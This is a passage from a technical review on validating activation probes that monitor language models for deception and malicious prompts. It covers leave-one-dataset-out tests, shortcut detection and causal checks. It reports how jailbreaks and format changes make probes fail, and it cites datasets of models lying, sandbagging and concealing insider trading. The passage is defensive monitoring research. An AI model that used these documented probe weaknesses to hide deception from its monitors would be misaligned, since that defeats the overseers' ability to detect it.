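Probes are often tested on a type of attack that was not in their training data. *BASIS* (2026) trained a separate probe on each of six types of prompt injection, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material a model has to process, and tested each probe on all six. On types a probe had not been trained on, the average loss per example was typically 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.69 for guessing. However, all the injections and clean examples came from the same benchmark, so only the type of injection was new in these tests.

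Changing only the style of attack can make a probe fail. Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe that averages over tokens. It missed 14% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, and 70% of the same requests after they applied known jailbreaks.

A translated test set is external only in its language, because translation keeps the topics, the situations and usually the labels. It is a good check for a developer whose users write in many languages, but it can't show whether a probe or classifier relies on a shortcut that translation preserves, such as the topic.

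Testing on another model's transcripts can mean applying the old probe's weights to the new model's activations or training a new probe on those activations. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.717 and 0.700 for probes for harmful replies whose weights were moved from the chat versions of a Mistral and a Llama model to the base versions. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests lost almost no performance when moved from base models to their successors. The old weights can't be used if the new model's activations have a different number of coordinates. A developer who then trains a new probe is testing the training recipe, and the new probe needs its own validation.

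The monitored model may read text that another model wrote. This matters little when detecting harmful requests but a great deal when detecting deception, because a model reading another model's lie is not itself lying.

Finally, a separately named dataset from the same generator is barely external. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, two widely used collections of harmful and harmless prompts, as sister datasets from one developer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that training on WildGuardMix may inflate scores on WildJailbreak. To check this, its researchers tested on 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared few phrases with the training data and used attack strategies absent from it. Performance dropped modestly on these prompts.

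An official test set can also differ from the training data it belongs to. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on most of WildGuardMix's training set and measured F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The probe for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 97.8 on the rest of the training set and 88.0 on the official test set. *Trust The Typical* (2026) notes that GPT-4 labelled the training set and people labelled the test set, which is one likely reason for the difference.

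### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A developer with data from several sources can use each one for testing and still train the final model on all of them. Clinical researchers with patients from several hospitals do this with internal-external validation. They fit a model to the patients from all but one hospital, test it on the patients from the hospital left out, and repeat this until each hospital has been left out once. They then fit the final model to all the patients. Machine-learning researchers call this procedure a leave-one-dataset-out test when the groups are datasets.

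Suppose the 300 transcripts come from five sources, each with 30 deceptive and 30 honest ones. The developer trains on four sources and tests on the fifth, repeating this for each source. Each split has 240 training and 60 test transcripts, as in five-fold cross-validation, but every test transcript comes from a source not used in training. The developer should also choose the layer and penalty by leaving out each of the four training sources in turn, because random inner folds would favour a layer that makes those sources easy to recognise. This gives five AUROCs, one for each held-out test source, and the lowest may matter more than the mean.

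### Eighteen datasets of malicious prompts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, used this test on probes that detect malicious prompts. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and harmless material such as office emails and general questions. The main probe was a logistic regression with a fixed ridge penalty. It took as input the final-layer activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at the last token of the user's message.

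Five-fold cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, and the test sets that came with six of the datasets gave 0.997. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn, after merging two very similar ones, the AUROC was 0.912. Three other models showed the same pattern:

| Model | Cross-validation | Datasets left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
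| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation also ranked the models misleadingly. Both Qwen probes did slightly better than the Llama probe in cross-validation, but much worse than it on unfamiliar datasets.

The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. With Llama and a threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of software tools, but 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. With the smallest Qwen model, it flagged none of the InjecAgent attacks. On one mixed dataset of injections, accuracy fell from 94.5% on the official test set to 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out of training. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

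Each probe had tens of thousands of training prompts, so overfitting to a small sample can't explain these results. More prompts from the same datasets would probably not have helped. A developer with 300 examples faces this problem in addition to those of a small sample.

Fomin calculated the AUROC of 0.912 by pooling the scores from all 17 remaining datasets, because six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and an AUROC requires both. Pooling compares malicious prompts scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another. If leaving out a dataset shifts all of a probe's scores up or down, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own test prompts well. Such shifts are likely, because the best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets. Pooling doesn't explain the whole gap, however, because accuracy on five datasets with a reasonable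 number of both kinds of prompt was also 12.5 points lower on average when Fomin left them out.

The probes were still useful compared with the alternatives. Fomin set the probe's threshold to give the same 3.0% false positive rate as Llama Guard, a text classifier from Meta. On datasets it had not seen, the probe caught 60% of the injections hidden in external data, while Llama Guard caught 27%. Of the direct harmful requests, which Llama Guard was built to detect, the probe caught 64% and Llama Guard caught 97%.

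### Why the usual remedies failed

When a dataset contains only malicious prompts, anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Its accuracy was 89% on raw activations and 97% on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

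Fomin then tried seven ways of making the probe ignore the source of a prompt. The table gives the change in accuracy on left-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from large datasets less weight, in proportion to size | −1.0 |
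| The same, in proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts within datasets | 0.0 |
| Switching off 22 features that depend on particular datasets (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

The most informative attempt removed the 16 directions that identify the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of email injections but lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry information about malice. This makes sense because an attack inside a tool's output differs from an office email in both format and intent, and a probe can't discard the difference in format without losing some of the difference in intent.

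The cause of the gap is still uncertain, because Fomin's own experiment counts against dataset shortcuts causing all of it. Fomin compared each autoencoder feature's weight in the full probe with its weight when a dataset was left out, and called a feature a shortcut if the weight fell by more than half or changed sign. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama, 14 were shortcuts. Switching off these 14 lowered the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, presumably because other features carried the same information.

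Changing what the model does with the prompt may be more promising than changing the probe's training. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses Fomin's test and adds an instruction asking the model to classify the input before the probe reads the activations. This made malicious and harmless prompts easier to separate across datasets, even when the instruction used meaningless category names. The method requires extra computation because the model has to process the instruction, while an ordinary probe reuses activations that already exist. The researchers say they aimed for better rankings and did not try to close the gap.

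Leaving out one dataset may be too easy a test if the probe can still learn from a similar one. When Fomin left out both datasets of direct harmful requests together, the share flagged fell from 71% to 45%. For jailbreaks and injections, leaving out the whole category changed the share by only about one percentage point.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

A transfer matrix shows more than an average because it gives a separate result for each pair of training and test datasets. Each row is a training dataset and each column is a test dataset, so the diagonal holds the internal results and the other cells hold the external ones.

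In August 2026 a researcher working alone computed such matrices for deception. The transcripts came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which had reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for its own probes on Llama-3.3-70B. There were three datasets of that model's replies:

| Dataset | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a character who may lie | 84 | 203 |
| Concealing insider trading | 80 | 91 |
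| Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test | 512 | 420 |

The researcher ran the replies through five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained a logistic probe for each combination of model and dataset. The probes' mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out transcripts from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 across the 30 combinations with a different test dataset.

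That average is partly due to one failure. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models, meaning they ranked the honest reply as more deceptive in 73% to 84% of pairs. The standard errors were below 0.02, so chance can't explain this. The other 25 combinations averaged 0.52, close to guessing.

A change in the mix of lies can't explain a reversal either, because a higher score now went with a lower chance of deception. The probes must have relied on something that accompanies lying in the role-plays and honesty in the sandbagging data. It may be format, since the role-plays are free conversations and the sandbagging replies are answers to multiple-choice questions. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 even on the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the labels correlate with some obvious feature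 of the text. The experiment did not identify that feature.

Multiplying the reversed scores by −1 would raise the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84. A developer could only know to do this after labelling some sandbagging transcripts, and the correction might be wrong for the next dataset.

These results do not show that Apollo Research's probes fail. The five small models read lies written by the 70-billion-parameter model, so at best a probe could detect that the small model recognised a lie in the text. Nobody else has repeated the test, and it covered only three datasets. The same full matrix still has to be run on the 70-billion-parameter model, and on smaller models using their own replies.

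### Probes that transferred well

The best favourable evidence concerns requests and conversations. McKenzie and colleagues used about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o to train probes that detect high-stakes conversations. GPT-4o first invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in the same subject area and with the same kinds of people. It then wrote a message for each situation, matching the two in length, tone, style and language, all of which varied across pairs. The researchers discarded many examples whose label was obvious from words like "minor" or "trivial", but a classifier based only on word counts was still right on 89% of the training data.

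One study trained probes on synthetic data and tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, posts about mental health, conversations with chatbots and records of software tool use. The average text length in these datasets ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 in the synthetic data. The probes' AUROC was above 0.99 on new synthetic examples and averaged 0.916 on the six outside datasets. A classifier that used only word statistics did much worse on the outside datasets, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary.

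The result has three weaknesses. GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the outside data, so a probe that had learned GPT-4o's particular way of labelling high stakes would score well on both. When the researchers labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time, which reduces this concern. They also removed examples that GPT-4o rated as intermediate or labelled with low confidence. Real traffic includes such cases, and a probe would classify them less accurately. Finally, the researchers had used separate samples from four of the six collections to choose the probe design, so only the other two were entirely new. On one of those, a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, the AUROC was 0.90. On the other, the mental-health posts, the probe did worse than nearly all the text classifiers.

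In January 2026 Wiryadi translated the outside collections into Indonesian, a language absent from the training data, and applied similar probes without retraining. The mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.897 to 0.887 on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. This loss of about 0.01 is much smaller than the loss from moving from synthetic to real data, which Wiryadi puts at 6% to 13%. The training data covered English, French, German and Hindi, so probes trained on one language might not transfer as well.

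Oldfield and colleagues tested their WildGuardMix probes on three other datasets. The figures below are for the linear probe on Gemma 3 at a fixed threshold.

| Test set | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, 200 standard requests | 99% | none in the set | – |
| ToxicChat | 79% | 13% | 33% |
| OpenAI moderation set | 85% | 33% | 54% |

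Oldfield and colleagues attribute the many false alarms mainly to differences in what counts as harmful. For example, their probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, which ToxicChat labels as harmless. But the low share of correct flags on ToxicChat is largely due to how few of its prompts count as toxic, only about 7%. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts and the same error rate on each, 86% of the flags would have been correct. The mix of harmful and harmless texts can't explain why the probe flagged a third of the harmless texts in the OpenAI set, so the difference in labelling is a better explanation there.

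### What the successes have in common

The most plausible explanation for the difference is how researchers built the training data. McKenzie and colleagues balanced every source of variation they thought of across both classes, so recognising an example's style does not help a probe guess its label. In Fomin's collection, a probe can often guess the label by recognising which dataset an example came from. Some probes for malicious prompts similarly score above 98% on familiar data by learning trigger words, then fail on data from other sources.

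How well the training data covers harmful requests also seems to matter. Oldfield and colleagues' probe caught 99% of the standard HarmBench requests after training on a large collection of harmful requests. Fomin's probe flagged 43% of all 400 HarmBench prompts after training on data that included only one dataset devoted to direct harmful requests, with 520 examples. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the full HarmBench set includes harder kinds of request and the probes read different models. Reading a different token also raised Fomin's figure to 65%.

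The probes also detect different kinds of properties. High stakes and harmful content are visible in the text, and most language models represent what a text is about. Deception depends on the beliefs and intentions behind the text, and a small model given a transcript it did not generate may not represent those. Model size alone is a weaker explanation, since McKenzie and colleagues still got a mean AUROC of 0.887 with an 8-billion-parameter model. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

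Sometimes a probe fails because of how it combines tokens. Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts. Another probe, which they trained in the same way but which used the highest value of a running average over tokens, missed only 2%. Evidently the activations still contained signs of the attacks, and averaging had diluted them. However, the second probe also raised false alarms on 14% of long harmless prompts, up from 0.5%.

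A developer who finds a large drop in performance can also retrain the probe with some labelled examples from the new source. McKenzie and colleagues found that just 32 such examples improved their probes, and that training first on the synthetic data still helped when they had 256. The retrained probe needs external validation on another source, because it has now been trained on data from this one.

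### How large an external test set should be

For many years, clinical researchers followed the rule that an external validation needs at least 100 events and 100 non-events. For the deception probe, that means 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts from the new source. A test of this size gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03 around an AUROC of 0.95 and ±0.06 around 0.80, using the Hanley-McNeil formula.

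Statisticians including Riley and Collins have since replaced the fixed number with a calculation. The researcher decides how precise each measure of performance has to be, works out the sample size for each and takes the largest. Measures of whether the probabilities are correct usually need more cases than the AUROC does. For the AUROC alone, the same formula gives these numbers of transcripts in each class:

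| Expected AUROC | For a 95% interval of ±0.05 | For ±0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 110 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 220 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 420 |
| 0.70 | 210 | 580 |

The developer should choose the number of test transcripts based on the AUROC that the probe might have on the new source, which may be far below its cross-validation AUROC. A probe with a cross-validation AUROC of 0.95 might get 0.80 on the new source, and estimating an AUROC of 0.80 takes nearly four times as many transcripts as estimating one of 0.95 with the same precision.

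Measuring error rates at a fixed threshold can require far more examples. If the probe flags 1 of 100 honest transcripts, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. To measure a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, the developer needs about 1,500 honest transcripts. These are usually easier to collect than dishonest ones.

The number of sources can matter more than the number of transcripts. Fomin's six purely malicious datasets each had at least 400 prompts, enough to estimate the share flagged in each to within about 5 percentage points. But the shares ranged from 43% to 99%, with a mean of 73%. If such shares are roughly normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval for a seventh dataset runs from about 14% to above 100%, so its upper limit isn't useful.

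A developer who can label 600 new transcripts would usually do better to take 100 from each of six sources than all 600 from one. With 50 transcripts of each class per source and a true AUROC of 0.80, each source's confidence interval would be about ±0.09. That is too wide to detect a small drop in AUROC, but narrow enough to reveal a probe that performs at chance or ranks the classes in reverse.

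## Testing what the probe has learned to detect

A probe can do well on data from several sources without detecting the property it is meant to detect, because the same shortcut may accompany that property in every dataset the developer has. For example, a probe meant to detect lying may instead detect instructions to lie, and so miss lies the model tells without being instructed to. Developers look for shortcuts by comparing the probe with simpler classifiers, changing its input texts, and altering the model's activations. The comparison takes minutes, while altering activations requires running the model again many times.

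### From a high score to "the model represents deception"

Suppose the probe trained on the 300 transcripts has an AUROC of 0.95 in nested cross-validation. To conclude that the model represents deception, one has to accept four premises:

1. The probe would do about as well on new transcripts of the same kind.
2. If so, the activations contain information that predicts the label.
3. That information is about deception, and not about something else that goes with the label in these transcripts.
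4. The transcripts labelled deceptive really are deceptive, and the others are not.

Sound validation supports premise 1, and premise 2 is hard to dispute. The argument fails at premise 3 when the probe can rely on a shortcut. If all 150 deceptive transcripts contain an instruction to lie and no honest one does, the labels for "received an instruction to lie" and "is lying" are identical. Training would produce the same probe for either, so no score on these transcripts can show which one it detects.

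When two variables always match in the training data, a probe could have learned to detect either one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the secret bit is the same as the answer the rules prescribe, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either. On rival trials, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

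Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model until it answered every rival falsely. On rival trials, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's low score therefore didn't mean that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the bit was written in the prompt, so its score shows only that the activations still contained the information, not that the model believed anything.

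A shortcut can also cause problems when it matches the label imperfectly. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object in an image-recognition network, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected images that a probe had wrongly flagged and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without the object. Although none of the second probe's training images contained the object, it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the standard probe. A probe for horses, for example, could presumably achieve much of its accuracy by detecting fields and fences.

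A deception probe may be detecting features of the prompt rather than deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, far more than the training data or the layer did. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. It found that a direction built to carry no information about testing still recovered much of each published score.

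### Comparing the probe with a text baseline

The easiest check is to train a classifier on the text alone and compare its performance with the probe's. Tsatsos used four kinds of input: single words, words plus adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. The baseline should receive the model's full input, including the system prompt, and use the same folds as the probe. In the running example, it would easily detect the instruction to lie and score close to 1.

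Published comparisons of probes with text baselines vary a lot. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for a text baseline on toxicity and jailbreaks, which tend to have distinctive vocabulary. On sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" reverses the meaning of a word, the baseline reached 0.83 and a probe reached 0.97. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for sycophantic replies beat a text baseline by only 0.01 to 0.08.

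When a probe and a text baseline score about the same on a dataset, the result can't show whether the probe relies on wording. The remedy is to test both on examples with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with probes that predict which capabilities a user's query calls for. On ordinary queries, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified 94% correctly and the text baselines 83% to 86%. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probe classified 60% correctly and the baselines 36% to 39%. The probe had evidently learned something beyond wording, although its 34-point drop suggests that it used wording too.

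A probe can be tested on held-out phrasings even with very little data. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) used 120 examples to test whether a model represents what a user wants from it. The probe beat a bag-of-words classifier on phrasings absent from the training data. The researchers then noticed that only one class contained an explicit directive, such as "be blunt". They repeated the test with a directive in both classes, and the probe still worked.

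A probe's apparent advantage depends on the baseline it is compared with. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared each probe with the strongest of four baselines. For predicting whether a small model would refuse a question or make up an answer, the probe's accuracy was 16.3 percentage points higher than the baseline's on one model and 7.4 points higher on another. For predicting whether the second model would answer correctly, the gain was only 2.4 points, which is within the noise. Kazei also notes that the probe's score is the highest from 29 layers, while the baseline's is the highest of four, so the probe would show a small advantage even with no signal.

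A very weak baseline exaggerates the probe's advantage. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a text baseline that scored below 0.5 on the two largest models, so the probe's margin over the baseline was larger than its margin over guessing.

### Removing telling words and tags

If a probe depends on particular words, deleting them from the test texts should make it perform worse. *The Illusion of Intent*, an ICML 2026 paper on probes for malicious intent, reports that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed highly predictive words. The drop shows heavy reliance on those words, but a probe that had only lost its cues would fall to about 0.5, the level expected by chance. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the edited malicious prompts scored lower than the benign ones in more than 90% of pairs, so the deletions must have done more than remove information.

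When deleting part of a prompt to test whether a probe depends on it, deleting a random span of the same length is a useful control. One developer did this for a probe meant to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. Removing a single tag from the prompt lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50, while removing a random span of the same length barely changed it. The developer concluded that the probe tracked the text of the prompt rather than the model's beliefs.

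That conclusion is probably right but doesn't follow from the deletion alone. The tag was also the model's only evidence that it was being monitored, so a perfect probe for that belief would also have dropped to 0.50. To tell the two explanations apart, the developer could replace the tag with the same information in different words, or keep the tag and tell the model that the tag no longer means anything. Deleting "bomb" from a request has the same problem, because it may also make the request harmless.

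### Changing the content and keeping the form

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by replacing harmful content instead of deleting it. The paper studied probes for malicious prompts on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the final-layer activation at the last token and was trained on one malicious dataset and one harmless one.

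The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets they had trained on. On other datasets they collapsed:

| Test prompts | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Held out from the training datasets | 99–100% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79–95% |
| HarmBench (malicious) | 0–31% |
| AdvBench (malicious) | 0.4–43% |

A badly placed threshold can't explain all of this, because one probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama flagged harmless prompts about ten times as often as malicious ones (5.4% of the Dolly prompts, compared with 0.5% of the HarmBench prompts).

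Wang and colleagues' text baseline was naive Bayes, a simple method that works from counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on the familiar datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%.

For the content swap, GPT-4o replaced the harmful terms in each malicious prompt with harmless ones while preserving the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as benign. When GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning, the probes classified 83% to 100% as benign. The probes had therefore been responding to the phrasing typical of the malicious datasets.

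Vocabulary also affected the probes. They raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions like how to kill a Python process. This test is easy to add because the prompts are public and need no new labels. A developer of a deception probe could write an equivalent set of honest transcripts about fraud, poker or espionage.

### Is harm missing from the activations, or did training never require it?

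The failure on cleaned prompts shows that these probes did not detect harm, though the models may still represent it. The training data contained no harmless prompts phrased like malicious ones, so a boundary based on phrasing fit the labels as well as one based on harm.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harm. When they asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. But they used the original prompts, which differ in phrasing as well as in harm, so the test doesn't show that the models could distinguish a prompt about a bomb from a similarly phrased one about bread. They also plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance and found that malicious and cleaned prompts clustered together. This is weak evidence against a representation of harm, because the activations may vary much less along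 the direction that represents it.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that a linear direction separated harmful from harmless requests in 12 models, but differences in phrasing can also produce this separation on ordinary datasets. Minimal pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless request have nearly identical wording, are more informative. Wu and Wei's probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 on such pairs, which would be hard to achieve if the activations contained no information about harm.

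An experiment on a different property shows how much the training data can matter. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or an ordinary user. Test questions usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and users' questions don't. Devbunova therefore collected prompts with all four combinations of source and format, using DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite users' questions as benchmark questions.

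| Share classified as a test | Test, rigid format | Test, casual format | User, casual format | User, rigid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the usual two groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

A probe trained on the usual set, which contains only rigid tests and casual user prompts, classified prompts almost entirely by their format. Training on tests and user prompts in both formats nearly eliminated this error. But all the casual "test" prompts came from one dataset of dialogues, and all the user prompts came from another source, so the improved probe might have learned to recognise those sources. When Devbunova tried it on AdvBench and HarmBench, which are also tests, it classified every prompt as coming from a user.

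In the running example, the two missing groups are lies told without an instruction to lie and honest answers given despite one. The developer can test the existing probe on both groups. If the probe detects the instruction rather than the lie, adding some of those transcripts to the training data may fix it.

### Separating lies from their usual companions

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* applied this approach to probes for truth and lies. Three models answered factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the relevant facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The dataset has 8,916 answers. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant, even if the answer was in character.

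In the basic test, each answer stays with the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by detecting the character. In a harder version, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt. They also built three datasets in which truth goes against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer the more probable one.
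- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes someone who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The user asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong answer is in square ones.

The table gives AUROCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
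|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after "be honest" or "be dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The new probe's data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

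The four earlier probes look similar in the first column. When both answers had the same prompt, two fell below chance, and on the compliance dataset all four ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. They scored an answer as true largely because it did what the user had asked.

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression trained on unusual data. Besides true and false statements, the data include yes/no questions with a system prompt instructing the model to give the wrong answer. Each question is paired with both answers, and the label depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the reply that follows the instruction is always the false one in these examples. The new probe's AUROC on the character answers was at least 0.900 for all three models under both prompt arrangements.

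The probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data so that neither correlated with the label. The results on the character answers are better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. Other confounds probably exist. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. All the answers were also single sentences about settled facts, which is very different from a model misleading its developers with selective truths.

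### Intervening on the probe's direction

None of these tests shows whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To find out, researchers change the activations and watch what the model does, as Emneby and colleagues did for birth years. Researchers can either add the probe's direction to the activations (steering) or remove it (ablation).

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used steering to separate harmfulness from refusal, which are easy to confuse. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless requests, and a refusal direction from refused and accepted ones. Adding either direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone could not be used to distinguish them. They then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the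 harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

This experiment was informative because the two explanations predicted opposite results. Simpler steering tests often can't show whether a probe has learned a shortcut. If the deception probe has learned to detect an instruction to lie, adding its direction to an honest model's activations might well make the model lie, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the probe detects deception.

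A different weakness of ablation is that it can leave the information in the activations. Suppose the activations store the same fact in two coordinates and the probe uses only the first. Setting that coordinate to zero disables the probe, but a new probe can use the second, and so can the model. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested for this in small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets. In every case, a probe retrained after the ablation of a single direction recovered the original accuracy. Whether or not the model's behaviour changes after an ablation, the result therefore doesn't show whether the model needed the information.

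Jiang's remedy is to keep removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the drop in task accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their task accuracy this way, but less than 3% when the directions were random.

Probes can also rely partly on information that the model makes little use of. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a truth probe for a Gemma model into the features of a sparse autoencoder. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the answers changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features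 changed 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller, with shared features changing 12% of answers and probe-only features changing 8.5%.

A monitor can be useful without passing any causal test, because a feature that reliably accompanies misuse is enough for detection even if the model never acts on it. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly judge their probes by detection performance. Causal evidence also doesn't guarantee good detection. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from their harmfulness direction, using 100 examples per class. On a Qwen model, it caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, but it caught 54% of jailbreaks that use fixed templates, compared with 91% for Llama Guard 3.

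Causal evidence is more valuable for deception probes than for most other probes, because developers have no confirmed examples of the lies they worry about most. If the model has to use a representation to deceive, a probe that reads it has some chance of working on new kinds of lie. A feature that merely accompanied the lies in the training data may be absent from new kinds, and a probe that relies on it would then miss them.

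### Checking the labels

All of these tests compare the probe's scores with labels, so any mistakes in the labels carry over into the results. The most common labelling shortcut is to call a transcript deceptive because its prompt asked for deception. Kumar did this with Gemma 3 models and then found that in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples the model had answered correctly despite the instruction. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 for the "deceptive" examples with false answers and 0.999 for those with correct answers. Kumar acknowledges that the probe detects the deceptive prompt. It could also be detecting an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, but the data contain no evidence favouring that explanation.

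Such errors inflate the score because the same mistake occurs in the training and test labels. Suppose 50 of the 150 transcripts labelled deceptive contain honest answers, and the probe detects the instruction perfectly. Its reported AUROC is then 1. With correct labels, there are 100 lies and 200 honest transcripts. The probe ranks the lies above 150 of the honest transcripts but does no better than chance at separating them from the other 50, so its true AUROC is (150 + 25)/200, or about 0.88.

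Random errors have the opposite effect. If a share *e* of the labels in each class is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the probe's scores, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2*e*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

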